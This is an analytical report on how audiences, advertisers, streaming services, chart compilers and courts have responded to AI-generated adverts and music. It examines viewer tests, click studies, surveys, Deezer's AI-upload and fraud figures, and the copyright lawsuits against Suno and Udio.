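System1's test measures how people feel while they watch an advert and uses this to predict the advert's effect on sales and brand growth, so the result is a forecast rather than a record of sales. The company separately measures how quickly people recognise the brand. The original commercial had received the top score of 5.9 stars in 2023, and the test could not show whether the AI remake was slightly less appealing. Viewers have known the lorries and the music for 30 years, and some may not have noticed that they were watching a new version. The scores show that AI did not spoil a much-loved advert for people who weren't thinking about AI, but they don't show that those people would love a new AI advert.

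The panel and the commenters differ partly because the commenters were self-selected, unlike System1's panel. If 10 million people see an advert and 3 per cent dislike it, 300,000 people have a reason to complain, more than enough to fill a comments page. Many critics were also artists and advertising professionals, whose work is at stake. Critics usually knew that AI had made the advert, which the panel had not been told. Both results can be right if most people enjoy the advert and some of those who learn that AI made it resent it.

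Coca-Cola's main commercial for Christmas 2026, "Enjoy Joy", shows families and friends at seasonal activities. Kelly (2026), in *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*, describes it as a change of direction after the backlash, and Reason Why's *Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026) reports that the company has given up AI in this year's advert. Coca-Cola's *It’s Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026) presents the advert as part of a returning campaign. If System1's panels are a good guide, the company has dropped a format that most viewers liked. Bad press may have been enough to persuade it, since a company gains little from Christmas adverts that cause an argument every year. But it may also have changed the advert for ordinary reasons, such as having already remade the same commercial twice.

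Coca-Cola has also used AI without much complaint. In 2023 its Create Real Magic website let fans generate pictures with the company's logo. The University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* describes research by Chang-Won Choi and Robert Magee, who think people accept AI more readily when a campaign clearly needs it. Without AI, thousands of fans could not have made personal artworks so easily, whereas animators could have drawn the lorries by hand. Another possible explanation is that the fans made the pictures themselves, and people are more comfortable using AI than seeing a company use it.

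### Matched adverts on news sites

People's clicks are better evidence of how they respond to adverts than the feelings they report, provided that researchers compare similar adverts. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied adverts placed by Taboola, which supplies advertising to sites such as MSN and USA Today. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that generated pictures with the model Stable Diffusion 2. The adverts were still images with captions, and the model is now very old, so the study is indirect evidence about video in 2026.

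Advertisers chose when to use the tool, and they may have used it for products that were easier or harder to sell. The researchers therefore looked for sibling adverts, some with AI images and some with human-made ones, that the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign and product. When one sibling stopped running, they ignored later results for the others, because advertisers tend to run successful adverts for longer. This left 4,633 adverts from 202 advertisers, in 1,186 matched groups. Taboola did not tell viewers which images were AI-generated.

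The click-through rate (clicks as a share of the times an advert is shown) was 0.76 per cent for the AI images and 0.65 per cent for the human-made ones. This 17 per cent lead for AI could reflect which products each group of images advertised, because the averages combine very different ones. *AI in disguise*, a later slide presentation of the research by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, includes examples for cheap gazebos and laptops. Suppose that gazebo adverts have a click-through rate of 1 per cent and laptop adverts 0.5 per cent, whether AI or a person made the image. If gazebos account for 52 per cent of the times people see AI images but 30 per cent of the times they see human-made ones, the averages will be 0.76 and 0.65 per cent, even though AI has made no difference.

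The lead disappeared when the researchers compared sibling ads. Their estimates imply that AI images drew about 7 per cent fewer clicks, or 4 per cent fewer after also allowing for captions, prices and visual features such as brightness. Neither difference was statistically significant. The second estimate is compatible with anything from 13 per cent fewer clicks to 6 per cent more, so the two kinds of image performed similarly, but the study can't show that they were exactly equal.

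The researchers then asked five online workers to judge whether each picture was human-made or AI-generated. The workers thought 41 per cent of the AI images and 25 per cent of the human-made ones were likely or definitely AI.

| Click-through rate (%) | Looked human-made, or raters were unsure | Looked AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Human-made image | 0.67 | 0.55 |

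These are raw averages too, but appearance still mattered when the researchers compared siblings. They estimated that an AI image that looked definitely human-made drew about a third more clicks than a human-made image that looked equally human. This advantage shrank as the images looked more artificial and disappeared soon after the point where raters were unsure. An AI image that looked definitely AI-generated drew about a fifth fewer clicks than a human-made image that looked just as artificial.

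People may avoid clicking on images that look AI-generated because they dislike garish pictures, rather than because they recognise them as AI. Strong colours were one of the features that made an image look AI-generated. The researchers allowed for colour and many other visual features, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Raters took large faces as a sign of human work, although the AI tool produced more of them.

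Among adverts meant to sell something, the share of clicks that led to a purchase did not differ significantly between those with AI images and those without. Smaller and less experienced advertisers gained more from AI images than large ones, perhaps because their own pictures had been worse. A later version of the study, described in MediaPost's *Almost Human AI*, used data from adverts shown more than 500 million times and reached the same main conclusions.

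Newer experiments have been more favourable to AI. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that adverts from a specially designed AI system drew more clicks than those by human designers. They also beat adverts from an AI model optimised only to produce attractive pictures, so what the system was optimised for mattered as well as the use of AI. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?* describes a study of 21,000 consumers in which personalised AI videos drew more clicks than either still images or a generic video. Personalisation may explain most of this result, but few companies could afford to film a separate advert for each customer without AI. The researchers also warn that novelty may explain part of the effect.

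### Ten commercials remade with Sora 2

Ipsos and two professors at Syracuse University compared human and AI commercials. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough* (2026) explains how they made the AI versions. Professor Adam Peruta gave Google's Gemini an existing 30-second commercial for each of ten brands, including Cheerios, Fiat and Visa. Gemini inferred the brief behind each one, including its audience, message and tone, then used that brief to devise a new advert and write a shot list. Peruta fed the shot list into OpenAI's Sora 2. The team sometimes needed several attempts to get a passable result, but nobody edited the one they chose.

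Ipsos tested all 20 adverts on 3,000 Americans, in conditions meant to be as distracting as ordinary viewing. The human-made adverts scored 14 per cent higher on a measure that predicts short-term sales and 17 per cent higher on one that predicts the brand's long-term health. Viewers also found them more entertaining (55 per cent against 48) and more imaginative (49 per cent against 46). Like System1's stars, the sales and brand scores are predictions based on people's reactions, though Ipsos has checked its measure against actual sales in earlier campaigns.

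At least three-quarters of the people who saw an AI advert did not confidently recognise it, but Ipsos and Syracuse University report different figures. Ipsos reports that 25 per cent were at least somewhat confident that AI had made the advert. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) gives 13 per cent, and reports that the same share of viewers wrongly suspected the human-made adverts. The two figures for AI adverts describe the same group and the same level of confidence, so one must be wrong. The Ipsos figure is safer to use because Ipsos collected the data and makes 25 per cent a headline finding. The university may have accidentally given the rate of false suspicions for both groups. If so, viewers had some ability to spot AI, because they suspected AI adverts about twice as often as human-made ones.

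Dislike of AI is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap in scores. The AI adverts seem to have been worse. They did best with simple product demonstrations, such as the one for the air freshener Febreze, and worst when the brief required a story. Fiat's brief specified rebellious humour, and its AI advert was among the least moving in the set. The pet shop Chewy's human-made Christmas advert, a sentimental story, scored highest.

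Yet the comparison favoured the human adverts in several ways. Syracuse University says they dated from before 2021, so their makers could not have used today's AI tools. Some viewers may have seen them before, which would make it easier to remember the brand each one advertised. They were also finished commercials that a client had approved and paid to broadcast, while the AI adverts were tested just as the model produced them. Professionals seldom use AI that way. The makers of the Kalshi commercial, for example, discarded more than 280 clips and edited the rest. Gemini also extracted each brief from the human advert, so the human advert was certain to fit it.

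Some of the human adverts may also have been at a disadvantage because of their age, if their clothes or cameras looked dated. But they can't all be as old as the university says, because one of the ten brands is Ray-Ban Meta, whose first smart glasses went on sale in September 2021.

Another weakness is that the study used only ten pairs of adverts. That is very few for judging AI advertising in general, even though the sample of 3,000 people gives a precise score for each advert. Syracuse University reports that the human adverts scored 11 points above Ipsos' benchmark on average and the AI adverts 5 points below it, a gap of 16. If a single outstanding advert such as Chewy's had beaten its AI rival by 70 points, the average gap among the other nine pairs would be only 10. The study is good evidence that an unedited Sora 2 advert is usually worse than a professional commercial, but it isn't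 a fair test of what an agency can do with AI.

An advertiser also has to weigh the money AI saves on production against the sales a weaker advert loses. Peruta (2026), in *Research*, an article for *Harvard Business Review*, accepts that AI lowers the cost of acceptable work. Suppose, roughly, that an AI advert produces 12 per cent fewer sales, as a 14 per cent lead for human-made adverts implies. A soft-drinks company that spends $10 million on airtime would waste $1.2 million to save perhaps $500,000 on filming. A local garage that spends $20,000 on airtime would waste $2,400 and might save $10,000. On these figures, AI makes sense for the garage but not for the soft-drinks company, even if no customer of either objected to it. This may be another reason why small advertisers benefited most from Taboola's tool.

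### What advertisers believe about viewers

Advertisers act on what they expect viewers to think, so misjudging viewers can create a barrier to adoption or hide one. Two surveys from 2026 appear to show advertisers misjudging viewers in opposite directions.

FreeWheel's *AI in TV Advertising* (2026) suggests that people who buy and sell advertising space are too pessimistic about how viewers respond to AI-generated adverts. FreeWheel, an advertising-technology company owned by Comcast, reports that 48 per cent of buyers and 39 per cent of sellers assume that viewers find these adverts off-putting, but only 10 per cent of viewers disliked the ones they saw. The figures come from almost 2,500 viewers but only 50 sellers.

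These percentages are hard to compare because the 48 per cent is a share of buyers and the 10 per cent is a share of viewers. A buyer who correctly thinks that AI adverts put off one viewer in ten could reasonably agree that viewers find them off-putting. To find out whether buyers overestimate the dislike, FreeWheel would need to ask them what share of viewers they think dislike AI adverts. The company also has an interest in the answer, because its report encourages advertisers to make many AI versions of the same advert.

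It is also unclear how many of the viewers knew they had watched AI adverts. Emmanuel Josserand of Comcast Advertising told Cross-Kovoor (2026), in *Is the Industry Aligned on AI's Role in TV Advertising?*, that the study deliberately used people who had been exposed to them. But according to FreeWheel, participants only needed to have recently seen an advert on television or a streaming service. FreeWheel also says viewers often prefer AI adverts "without even knowing they are built with AI", in which case many were judging the advert rather than the use of AI.

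The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, and the research firm Sonata Insights found that advertising executives overestimated how positively young consumers felt about AI-generated adverts. MarketingProfs reports that 82 per cent of executives believed Gen Z and millennial consumers felt positive about these adverts, but only 45 per cent of those consumers did. This 37-point gap was up from 32 points in 2024. According to Tubefilter (2026), 20 per cent of consumers called brands that use AI manipulative, compared with 10 per cent of executives.

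The text of Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026) wrongly describes young consumers as less hostile than executives assume, though its headline, which calls consumers "more bearish", matches the data. Debra Aho Williamson, who wrote the study, told Beet.TV that she had expected young people to warm to AI adverts as they saw more of them.

The IAB asked 104 executives at companies that spend at least $1 million a year on media, whereas FreeWheel mostly asked people who buy airtime. Airtime buyers may know less about what young people think, or more about which adverts draw complaints from viewers. The questions also differed, and someone can believe that young people feel "somewhat positive" about AI adverts in general but still expect them to find many of those adverts off-putting. So the surveys don't establish that advertisers as a whole lean either way.

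Consumers' own answers vary just as much. Gallup found 49 per cent negative responses and FreeWheel found 10 per cent, but the two surveys asked people to judge different things.

| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US adults | Businesses using AI to create adverts | 49% negative, 19% positive |
| IAB and Sonata | US consumers aged 16 to 43 | AI-generated adverts in general | 45% positive |
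| FreeWheel | US adults who had recently seen an advert on TV or streaming | AI-generated adverts they had seen | 10% disliked them |

People answering Gallup's question were all thinking about AI, but someone watching a commercial may never suspect that AI was used. If 49 per cent of people dislike any advert they recognise as AI-made, and 25 per cent recognise one when they see it, as in the Ipsos study, about 12 per cent will dislike it for that reason. This is close to FreeWheel's figure, though the match may be luck, since the numbers come from different samples and some people would dislike the advert anyway. The calculation still shows that a widely held objection can produce very little dislike of a particular advert.

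The gap between Gallup and the IAB is harder to explain, because both asked about AI advertising in general. Gallup offered a neutral answer, and some people who chose it might have answered "somewhat positive" in the IAB's survey. The IAB also asked only people under 44, but this should have made its results more negative, since younger people were more negative in both surveys. EMARKETER's *AI ads win over millennials, but Gen Z still isn't convinced* reports that 39 per cent of the IAB's Gen Z respondents felt negative about AI adverts, compared with 20 per cent of millennials.

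Advertisers are using generative AI in more of their video adverts. Beet.TV cites EMARKETER's estimate that they used it to make or enhance 22 per cent of video adverts in 2024, and its projection that this share will reach 39 per cent in 2026.

### Withdrawn adverts and promises not to use AI

A few advertisers have withdrawn AI-generated advertisements after criticism. In December 2025 McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-generated commercial that used a series of festive disasters to portray Christmas as "the most terrible time of the year". Viewers criticised it online, and the company removed it within days. McGraw Hill (2026) lists McDonald's and the fashion house Valentino among brands whose customers have turned against them for using AI imagery.

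The script of the McDonald's Christmas advert caused trouble as well as the use of AI, although the case is often cited as proof that audiences reject AI adverts. The advert told people Christmas was terrible, and the company acknowledged that many of its customers see it as the most wonderful time of the year. The same script filmed with actors might also have annoyed them. The withdrawal does not show that sales fell. Taking down a Christmas advert in December also costs much less than cancelling a film, because the advert has only a few weeks left to run.

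During the 2024 Olympics, Google withdrew an advert for its Gemini chatbot that showed a father using it to help his daughter write to an athlete she admired. People objected to the idea that a child should let a machine write a heartfelt letter. They would have objected however Google had made the film, so complaints about an advert for AI are poor evidence of how audiences respond to adverts made with AI.

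Other companies advertise the absence of AI. LEGO's World Cup campaign with Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo carried the hashtag #HonestlyItsNotAI, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*. The clothing brand Aerie and the nappy company Coterie have also promised human-made content, but Aerie still uses AI to adjust lighting after a shoot, and Coterie uses it in customer service and to run its business more efficiently. Aerie and Coterie have kept AI out of the parts of an advert that people object to most and used it where YouGov's and Gallup's respondents were more tolerant.

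For Christmas 2026, Levi's has released a campaign in claymation, which animators make by moving clay models a little at a time. Karlovitch (2026) notes in *Levi’s claymation holiday campaign celebrates handmade craft amid AI bloat* that the company's previous back-to-school campaign brought in less demand than expected. Levi's therefore had reason to try something new regardless of AI, and strong Christmas sales would not show how much the claymation contributed.

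LEGO's hashtag suggests that the company expected viewers to suspect that a film with several of the world's most famous footballers was fake. If viewers start to doubt every spectacular advert, companies that pay for real footballers will have more to gain from saying that the footage is real.

### Political adverts in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns have adopted AI advertising faster than almost any other advertisers, even though Meltwater's respondents accepted AI in political adverts much less often than in product adverts. Deck (2026) reports for the journalism site Nieman Lab that campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms. This was more than 3,000 times the total for the 2024 elections, so the earlier total must have been about $62,000 or less.

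The $187 million is what campaigns spent promoting the adverts, not a measure of how much AI went into them. An earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, covered 220 adverts generated at least partly by AI. Advertisers had spent at least $137 million on them by mid-October, an average of more than $600,000 an advert (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). With so much spent on promotion, cheaper production can't be the only attraction. AI also lets campaigns show things that never happened. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) describes attack adverts that put opponents in compromising, invented situations.

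In *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws.

Political campaigns also have less to fear from public disapproval than Coca-Cola does. Coca-Cola needs people to like it for decades, and its customers can easily buy another brand. A campaign ends after polling day, and an attack advert only has to make people think worse of the opponent. Voters who find the advert distasteful must still choose between the same few candidates, and are unlikely to switch parties over it.

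Deck reports that 90 per cent of the AI adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. This difference between the parties could reflect what each party's supporters and donors will tolerate, or what its consultants consider acceptable. General public dislike of AI can't explain it, because both parties were appealing to the same electorate.

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that such adverts may harm the candidates who use them, because Americans distrust AI. It cites the widespread criticism of Andrew Cuomo's AI adverts about Zohran Mamdani, who defeated him in New York's 2025 mayoral election. But Mamdani had already beaten Cuomo in the Democratic primary, so the result is little evidence of the adverts' effect. AI videos helped make another candidate, Spencer Pratt, better known in California, though fans produced many of them. A campaign could measure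 the effect of AI adverts more reliably by showing one in some randomly chosen districts and a conventional advert with the same message in others, then comparing the votes.

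## How the music business has used AI, and how listeners responded

People could generate complete songs with singing well before they could generate watchable films, so music gives an early view of what happens once generated work is cheap. Listeners also risk less than cinema-goers did with *Sanxingdui*, because streaming subscribers pay nothing extra to try an AI song and can skip it after five seconds. If few people play such songs, price can't be the reason.

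### Uploads and plays on Deezer

Deezer is the only streaming service that publishes counts of AI music, according to SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026). The table also includes earlier figures from Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily* and *The MBW Database*, and later figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

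| Date | AI tracks uploaded a day | Share of new uploads | Share of all streams | AI streams judged fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | About 0.5% | Up to 70% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Not given | Up to 85% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% | 85% (in 2025) |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | 1–3% | Up to 85% (in 2025) |

Fraudulent streams come mostly from bots, which play songs so that the uploader can collect royalties. If AI songs made up 1 to 3 per cent of all streams, and 85 per cent of the AI streams in April were fraudulent, people's own listening to AI songs made up 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

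This estimate is rough because it combines a fraud rate for 2025 with a share of streams for 2026. Deezer usually gives the fraud rate as "up to" 85 per cent, so genuine listening could be higher. The figures for November 2025 imply that genuine listening made up at least 0.15 per cent of streams that month (30 per cent of 0.5 per cent). Daily uploads rose by 80 per cent between November and June, but genuine listening may have tripled or not grown at all.

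Comparing uploads with streams also exaggerates how much people avoid AI songs, because uploads are all new, while streams include decades of old favourites. AI's share of the catalogue is a better basis for comparison. Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* compares the 13.4 million AI tracks that Deezer found in 2025 with a catalogue of 120 million songs. It gives the share as roughly 1 per cent, but it is about 11 per cent. Even on this basis, people play AI songs far less than their share of the catalogue would suggest, though the same is true of most songs by unknown musicians. A fair test would compare AI tracks with human ones uploaded in the same week by musicians with no following.

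Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why they make up a small share of streams. The estimate therefore measures how much people play AI songs when the service never suggests them.

Missed tracks are probably a smaller problem. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks, or 180 of the 90,000 that arrive each day. But the company sells the detector, and a song from an unfamiliar generator may be harder to catch. The counts also leave out AI-assisted songs, which Deezer's chief executive told Reuters are harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter* (2026).

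The playlists that new Deezer subscribers bring from other services give some idea of what people listen to there. More than 53,000 people brought playlists when they joined in October 2026, and nearly 57 per cent of them had at least one fully AI-generated track. In a separate survey that Deezer published with this figure, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no such tracks. Many people evidently save AI songs without realising it.

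Having one AI track is a low bar, however. Suppose that each library holds 500 songs and that every saved song has a 0.17 per cent chance of being AI-generated. The share of libraries with at least one AI song would then be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0017)^{500} \approx 0.57.$$

Real libraries vary in size, and someone who likes one AI song may save several. But the 57 per cent figure is consistent with AI songs making up a tiny share of the music people save.

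### Who loses money to AI songs

Most streaming services divide royalties pro rata, so an artist with 1 per cent of the streams receives 1 per cent of the money. If a month's royalties were €1 million and AI tracks had 2 per cent of the streams, then without fraud checks their uploaders would receive €20,000 that would otherwise have gone to other musicians. If the service excluded 85 per cent of the AI streams as fraudulent, the uploaders would receive about €3,000. Musicians' losses therefore depend more on how well a service detects fraud than on whether listeners like AI songs.

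Streaming fraud is also much older than song generators. Deezer found that 8 per cent of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Even at their current 1 to 3 per cent share of streams, AI tracks would account for only about 11 to 32 per cent of that fraud.

In a widely quoted forecast, CISAC, which represents royalty societies, says that AI could put nearly 25 per cent of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. Deezer's figures don't suggest losses on that scale yet, and the company calls the effect on human artists' royalties on its service minimal. Losses may be larger on services with weaker checks. In September 2026 Universal, the largest record company, sued DistroKid, which delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services. Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'* reports Universal's claim that DistroKid floods the services with mass-generated content.

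### AI acts that found an audience

A few AI acts have attracted real listeners. The Velvet Sundown, a rock band with no human members, had about a million plays on Spotify in June 2025. It released two albums before its creators admitted that AI had made its music, pictures and backstory, according to OC&C Strategy Consultants' *AI in Music Machines vs Musicians* (2026). Many early listeners presumably thought the band was real, so their plays show that they could enjoy the songs but not that they accepted AI music. Curiosity probably added more plays once the press began to question whether the musicians existed.

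Xania Monet and Breaking Rust are better evidence of acceptance, because Michigan Public describes both as self-disclosed AI projects. Monet is an invented R&B singer. Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs and performances. Billboard reported that Monet had signed a multimillion-dollar contract with Hallwood Media. The contract shows that one company expected an audience, but people who love the songs may be responding to Jones's lyrics.

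Breaking Rust's AI-generated song "Walk My Walk" reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in 2025. That chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, and a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on it, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). At a typical price of $1.29, a thousand downloads cost $1,290, so a small group of fans or a single promoter could put a song on the chart. Some people did pay for the song, and they could have looked up its origin, but its chart position doesn't show that every buyer knew AI had made it or that it was the most popular country song in America.

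### Cloned singers and generated music videos

In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd. The producer said openly that the voices were AI-generated, and this was much of the attraction. Listeners played the song hundreds of thousands of times before streaming services removed it at Universal's request.

The dance act Haven had a similar experience in autumn 2025 with "I Run", whose AI-altered vocals reminded many listeners of the British singer Jorja Smith. Streaming services took the song down after complaints. Haven re-recorded it with a human singer, and the new version entered the UK Top 40. Listeners evidently liked the song with either voice, although publicity about the removal may have helped the second version.

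Singers object to losing income and control. Michigan Public reports that the R&B singer SZA complained about AI covers of Olivia Dean's songs appearing almost as soon as the originals, when Dean "can't even collect the streams". SZA also said that the problem disproportionately affected Black music, and called some of the results stereotypical "struggle music". Paying artists would address the lost income but not the stereotyping.

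AI can also restore a voice without inventing a performance. For "Now and Then" (2023), the surviving Beatles used software to separate John Lennon's singing from the piano on an old home recording. They announced this beforehand, and the song still reached number one in Britain. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 45 per cent of respondents thought it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54 per cent thought it unacceptable to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement.

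There is less evidence about generated music videos. In 2024 the director Paul Trillo used Sora to make one for "The Hardest Part" by the American musician Washed Out, generating about 700 clips and using 55 of them. Some viewers admired the result and others objected to the use of AI. Anyone who disliked the video could still play the song without watching it, so neither video views nor song streams measure how much the generated images put people off.

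### Label, filter, ban or admit

Streaming services have responded differently to the same flood of uploads. The table draws on SoundGuys, Paste and Deezer, and on Fortune (2026) for Spotify.

| Service | Policy on AI songs |
|---|---|
| Deezer | Detects and labels them, keeps them out of recommendations, and deletes those used for fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Qobuz | Detects and labels them |
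| Spotify | Asks creators to label them, and lets artists credit the AI they used |
| Apple Music | Asks artists and record companies to report them |
| Tidal | Labels them and pays no royalties |
| Bandcamp | Bans them |

Detection catches people who don't disclose that they used AI, but it works poorly on AI-assisted songs. Self-reporting can cover a generated backing vocal that no detector would pick up, if the artist is willing to disclose it. Tidal's policy removes the financial motive for fraud while keeping the songs available. Bandcamp's ban suits a shop where fans go to support musicians directly, and it probably drives away few customers.

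Deezer is also adding a switch that removes AI songs from search results. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, promised it before the end of 2026, and Reuters reported in November that it would arrive in December. In Deezer's latest survey, 41 per cent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. If Deezer publishes how many people turn the switch on, that figure will show how many act on this preference.

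Chart compilers have to decide whether an AI song can count as a hit. In July 2026 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed three conditions: the song must be mainly the work of a person, its popularity must not come from fraud, and any AI tool involved must have a licence for the music it was trained on. *Majors and Indies Unite for Global AI Music Chart Standards* (Houghton, 2026) reports that leading independent companies also backed common rules.

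Australia's record industry association announced a chart rule in August that takes account of principles from IFPI, the industry's international body (Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts*, 2026). The rule bars wholly AI-generated songs but admits those that are "substantially human made" (Washenko, *Australia's recording association bans AI-made music from charts*, 2026). Mixmag MENA's *IFPI sets new principles for AI-generated music to qualify for official charts* lists 13 countries in the Middle East and North Africa whose official charts are adopting the principles.

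These rules have public support. In 2026, 60 per cent of Deezer's respondents wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. But the condition about licensed tools protects copyright owners rather than listeners. Two songs that sound the same and took the same human effort could be treated differently because only one was made with a licensed tool. The condition also makes licences more valuable, which helps the companies that sell them.

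Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that the rules examine the recording and ignore the writing. A singer could perform words and a tune from a chatbot and still qualify, while Monet's songs, in which a generated voice sings a poet's words, might not. Judging only the recording is defensible if audiences care most about who performs, as they seem to in film, but it makes "human-made" a misleading description of the music allowed on the charts.

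### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

In June 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Universal and Warner settled with Udio in late 2025. Warner was the second to settle, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025.

| Dispute | Position in early December 2026 |
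|---|---|
| Universal and Warner against Udio | Settled, with licences |
| Sony against Udio | Two lawsuits continue |
| Warner against Suno | Settled, with a licence |
| Universal and Sony against Suno | Two lawsuits continue |
| GEMA against Suno | GEMA won in July 2026, but the judgment was not final |
| GEMA against OpenAI | GEMA won in November 2025, and OpenAI appealed |

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits taking audio from YouTube with a downloading program called YT-DLP, and Music Business Worldwide's *Udio admits to scraping YouTube audio for AI training* describes a similar admission by Udio. Both companies argue that training on this audio was fair use. The record companies also accuse them of bypassing YouTube's technical protection, a separate offence under American law. In April 2026 a judge let Sony pursue this claim against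 Udio but said he needed more facts to decide whether YouTube's measures control access.

The record companies' first case against Suno covers 560 recordings. Universal and Sony filed a second in September 2026, covering 60,202. At the legal maximum of $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, Suno's possible liability rises from $84 million to about $9 billion. A court would be unlikely to award that much, but even a small chance of it could frighten investors. Suno has asked the judge to pause the second case until he rules on fair use in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), the motions that could settle that question are due by 22 June 2027, three years after the first lawsuit began.

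The ruling may also decide whether market dilution counts as harm. The record companies can cite Deezer's figures on the large number of uploads, and Suno can reply that the same figures show hardly anyone plays them.

MLex (2026) reports that Sony filed a second case of its own against Udio in July, over 30,117 recordings. Udio must give Sony a sample of users' prompts and the resulting songs by 18 December, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026). The sample could show how often people ask for imitations of Sony's artists. Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reports that owners of rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued in November.

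### GEMA's German cases

GEMA, the German royalty society, has gone further in court than anyone in the United States. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court held that Suno had infringed the copyright in six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that GEMA gave Suno a song's title, lyrics and musical style and received recognisable versions of the song. The court concluded that the model had memorised the songs, and that storing the model on German servers was itself copying.

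GEMA repeated its prompts between 4 and 176 times and submitted the closest matches, so the evidence can't show how often an ordinary user would get a match that close. The court still held Suno responsible because the prompts were simple and the similarities came from the model's design and training data.

The judges also applied American law to the training in the United States, and decided that all four fair-use factors favoured the composers. American courts don't have to follow that decision, but the judgment orders Suno to stop using the six works for training in the United States and to pay damages that the court has yet to calculate. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* calls this the first European ruling on AI training in the United States. If the ruling stands, a developer won't be able to avoid European copyright claims just by training its model abroad.

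### What the licences allow

The two settlements led to very different products. Udio plans a "walled garden", in which users can generate songs only in the styles of artists who have agreed, and can't take those songs off the platform. Suno's agreement with Warner allows users to distribute what they make, according to Unchained Music's *Music Industry News*. When Udio stopped downloads after settling with Universal, so many customers complained that it briefly let them retrieve their existing songs.

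Suno's training data is still disputed, even though the company now licenses music. Boisvert (2026) reports in *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* that in September 2026 Suno introduced a model trained on licensed music. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony allege Suno found an indirect way to train its new models on unlicensed music as well.

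Artists and songwriters can choose whether to let the generators use their voice, likeness or style, and are paid if they agree. This gives a famous singer real control but does less for the session guitarist on the same recording, whose playing may help train a model even though nobody would ask for it by name. A record company's consent also doesn't guarantee that performers get a share. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them (Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*).

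### Why record companies chose to license

The risks of going to trial probably explain the record companies' move to licensing better than listeners' approval does. Universal and Warner settled in late 2025, while Luminate was recording a fall in listeners' interest in AI music. A trial could establish that training is fair use, leaving the record companies with no training licenses to sell, or it could bankrupt the developers before they paid much. A settlement brings in money sooner and lets the record companies influence what the product does.

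Sony's position supports this view. It is still suing Suno and Udio, but it has licensed its music to Klay, a start-up that lets people alter existing recordings and trains its AI only on licensed ones. Sony therefore seems to object to particular terms more than to AI. The AI Musicpreneur, an industry blog, reported in April 2026 that Universal and Sony had reached an impasse with Suno over downloads. Downloads matter because a song can compete with Sony's artists on Spotify only if users can take it out of the app. Suno has meanwhile found other partners, including the German company BMG, which agreed a licence within two weeks of the Munich judgment.

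The companies also sell to people who want to make songs, and these may not be the people who dislike hearing AI-generated ones. Suno sells subscriptions to its users and earns that money even if nobody else plays their songs. Deezer's counts exclude songs played only inside a generator's app, so they measure little of this market.

Listeners' attitudes could matter more for the next products, with which Spotify and several generators want fans to remix existing songs using AI. Young listeners have turned most sharply against new songs that imitate existing artists, and Schomer told Michigan Public that this could make attracting users an "uphill battle". Fans may feel differently about a remix they make themselves with the singer's permission.
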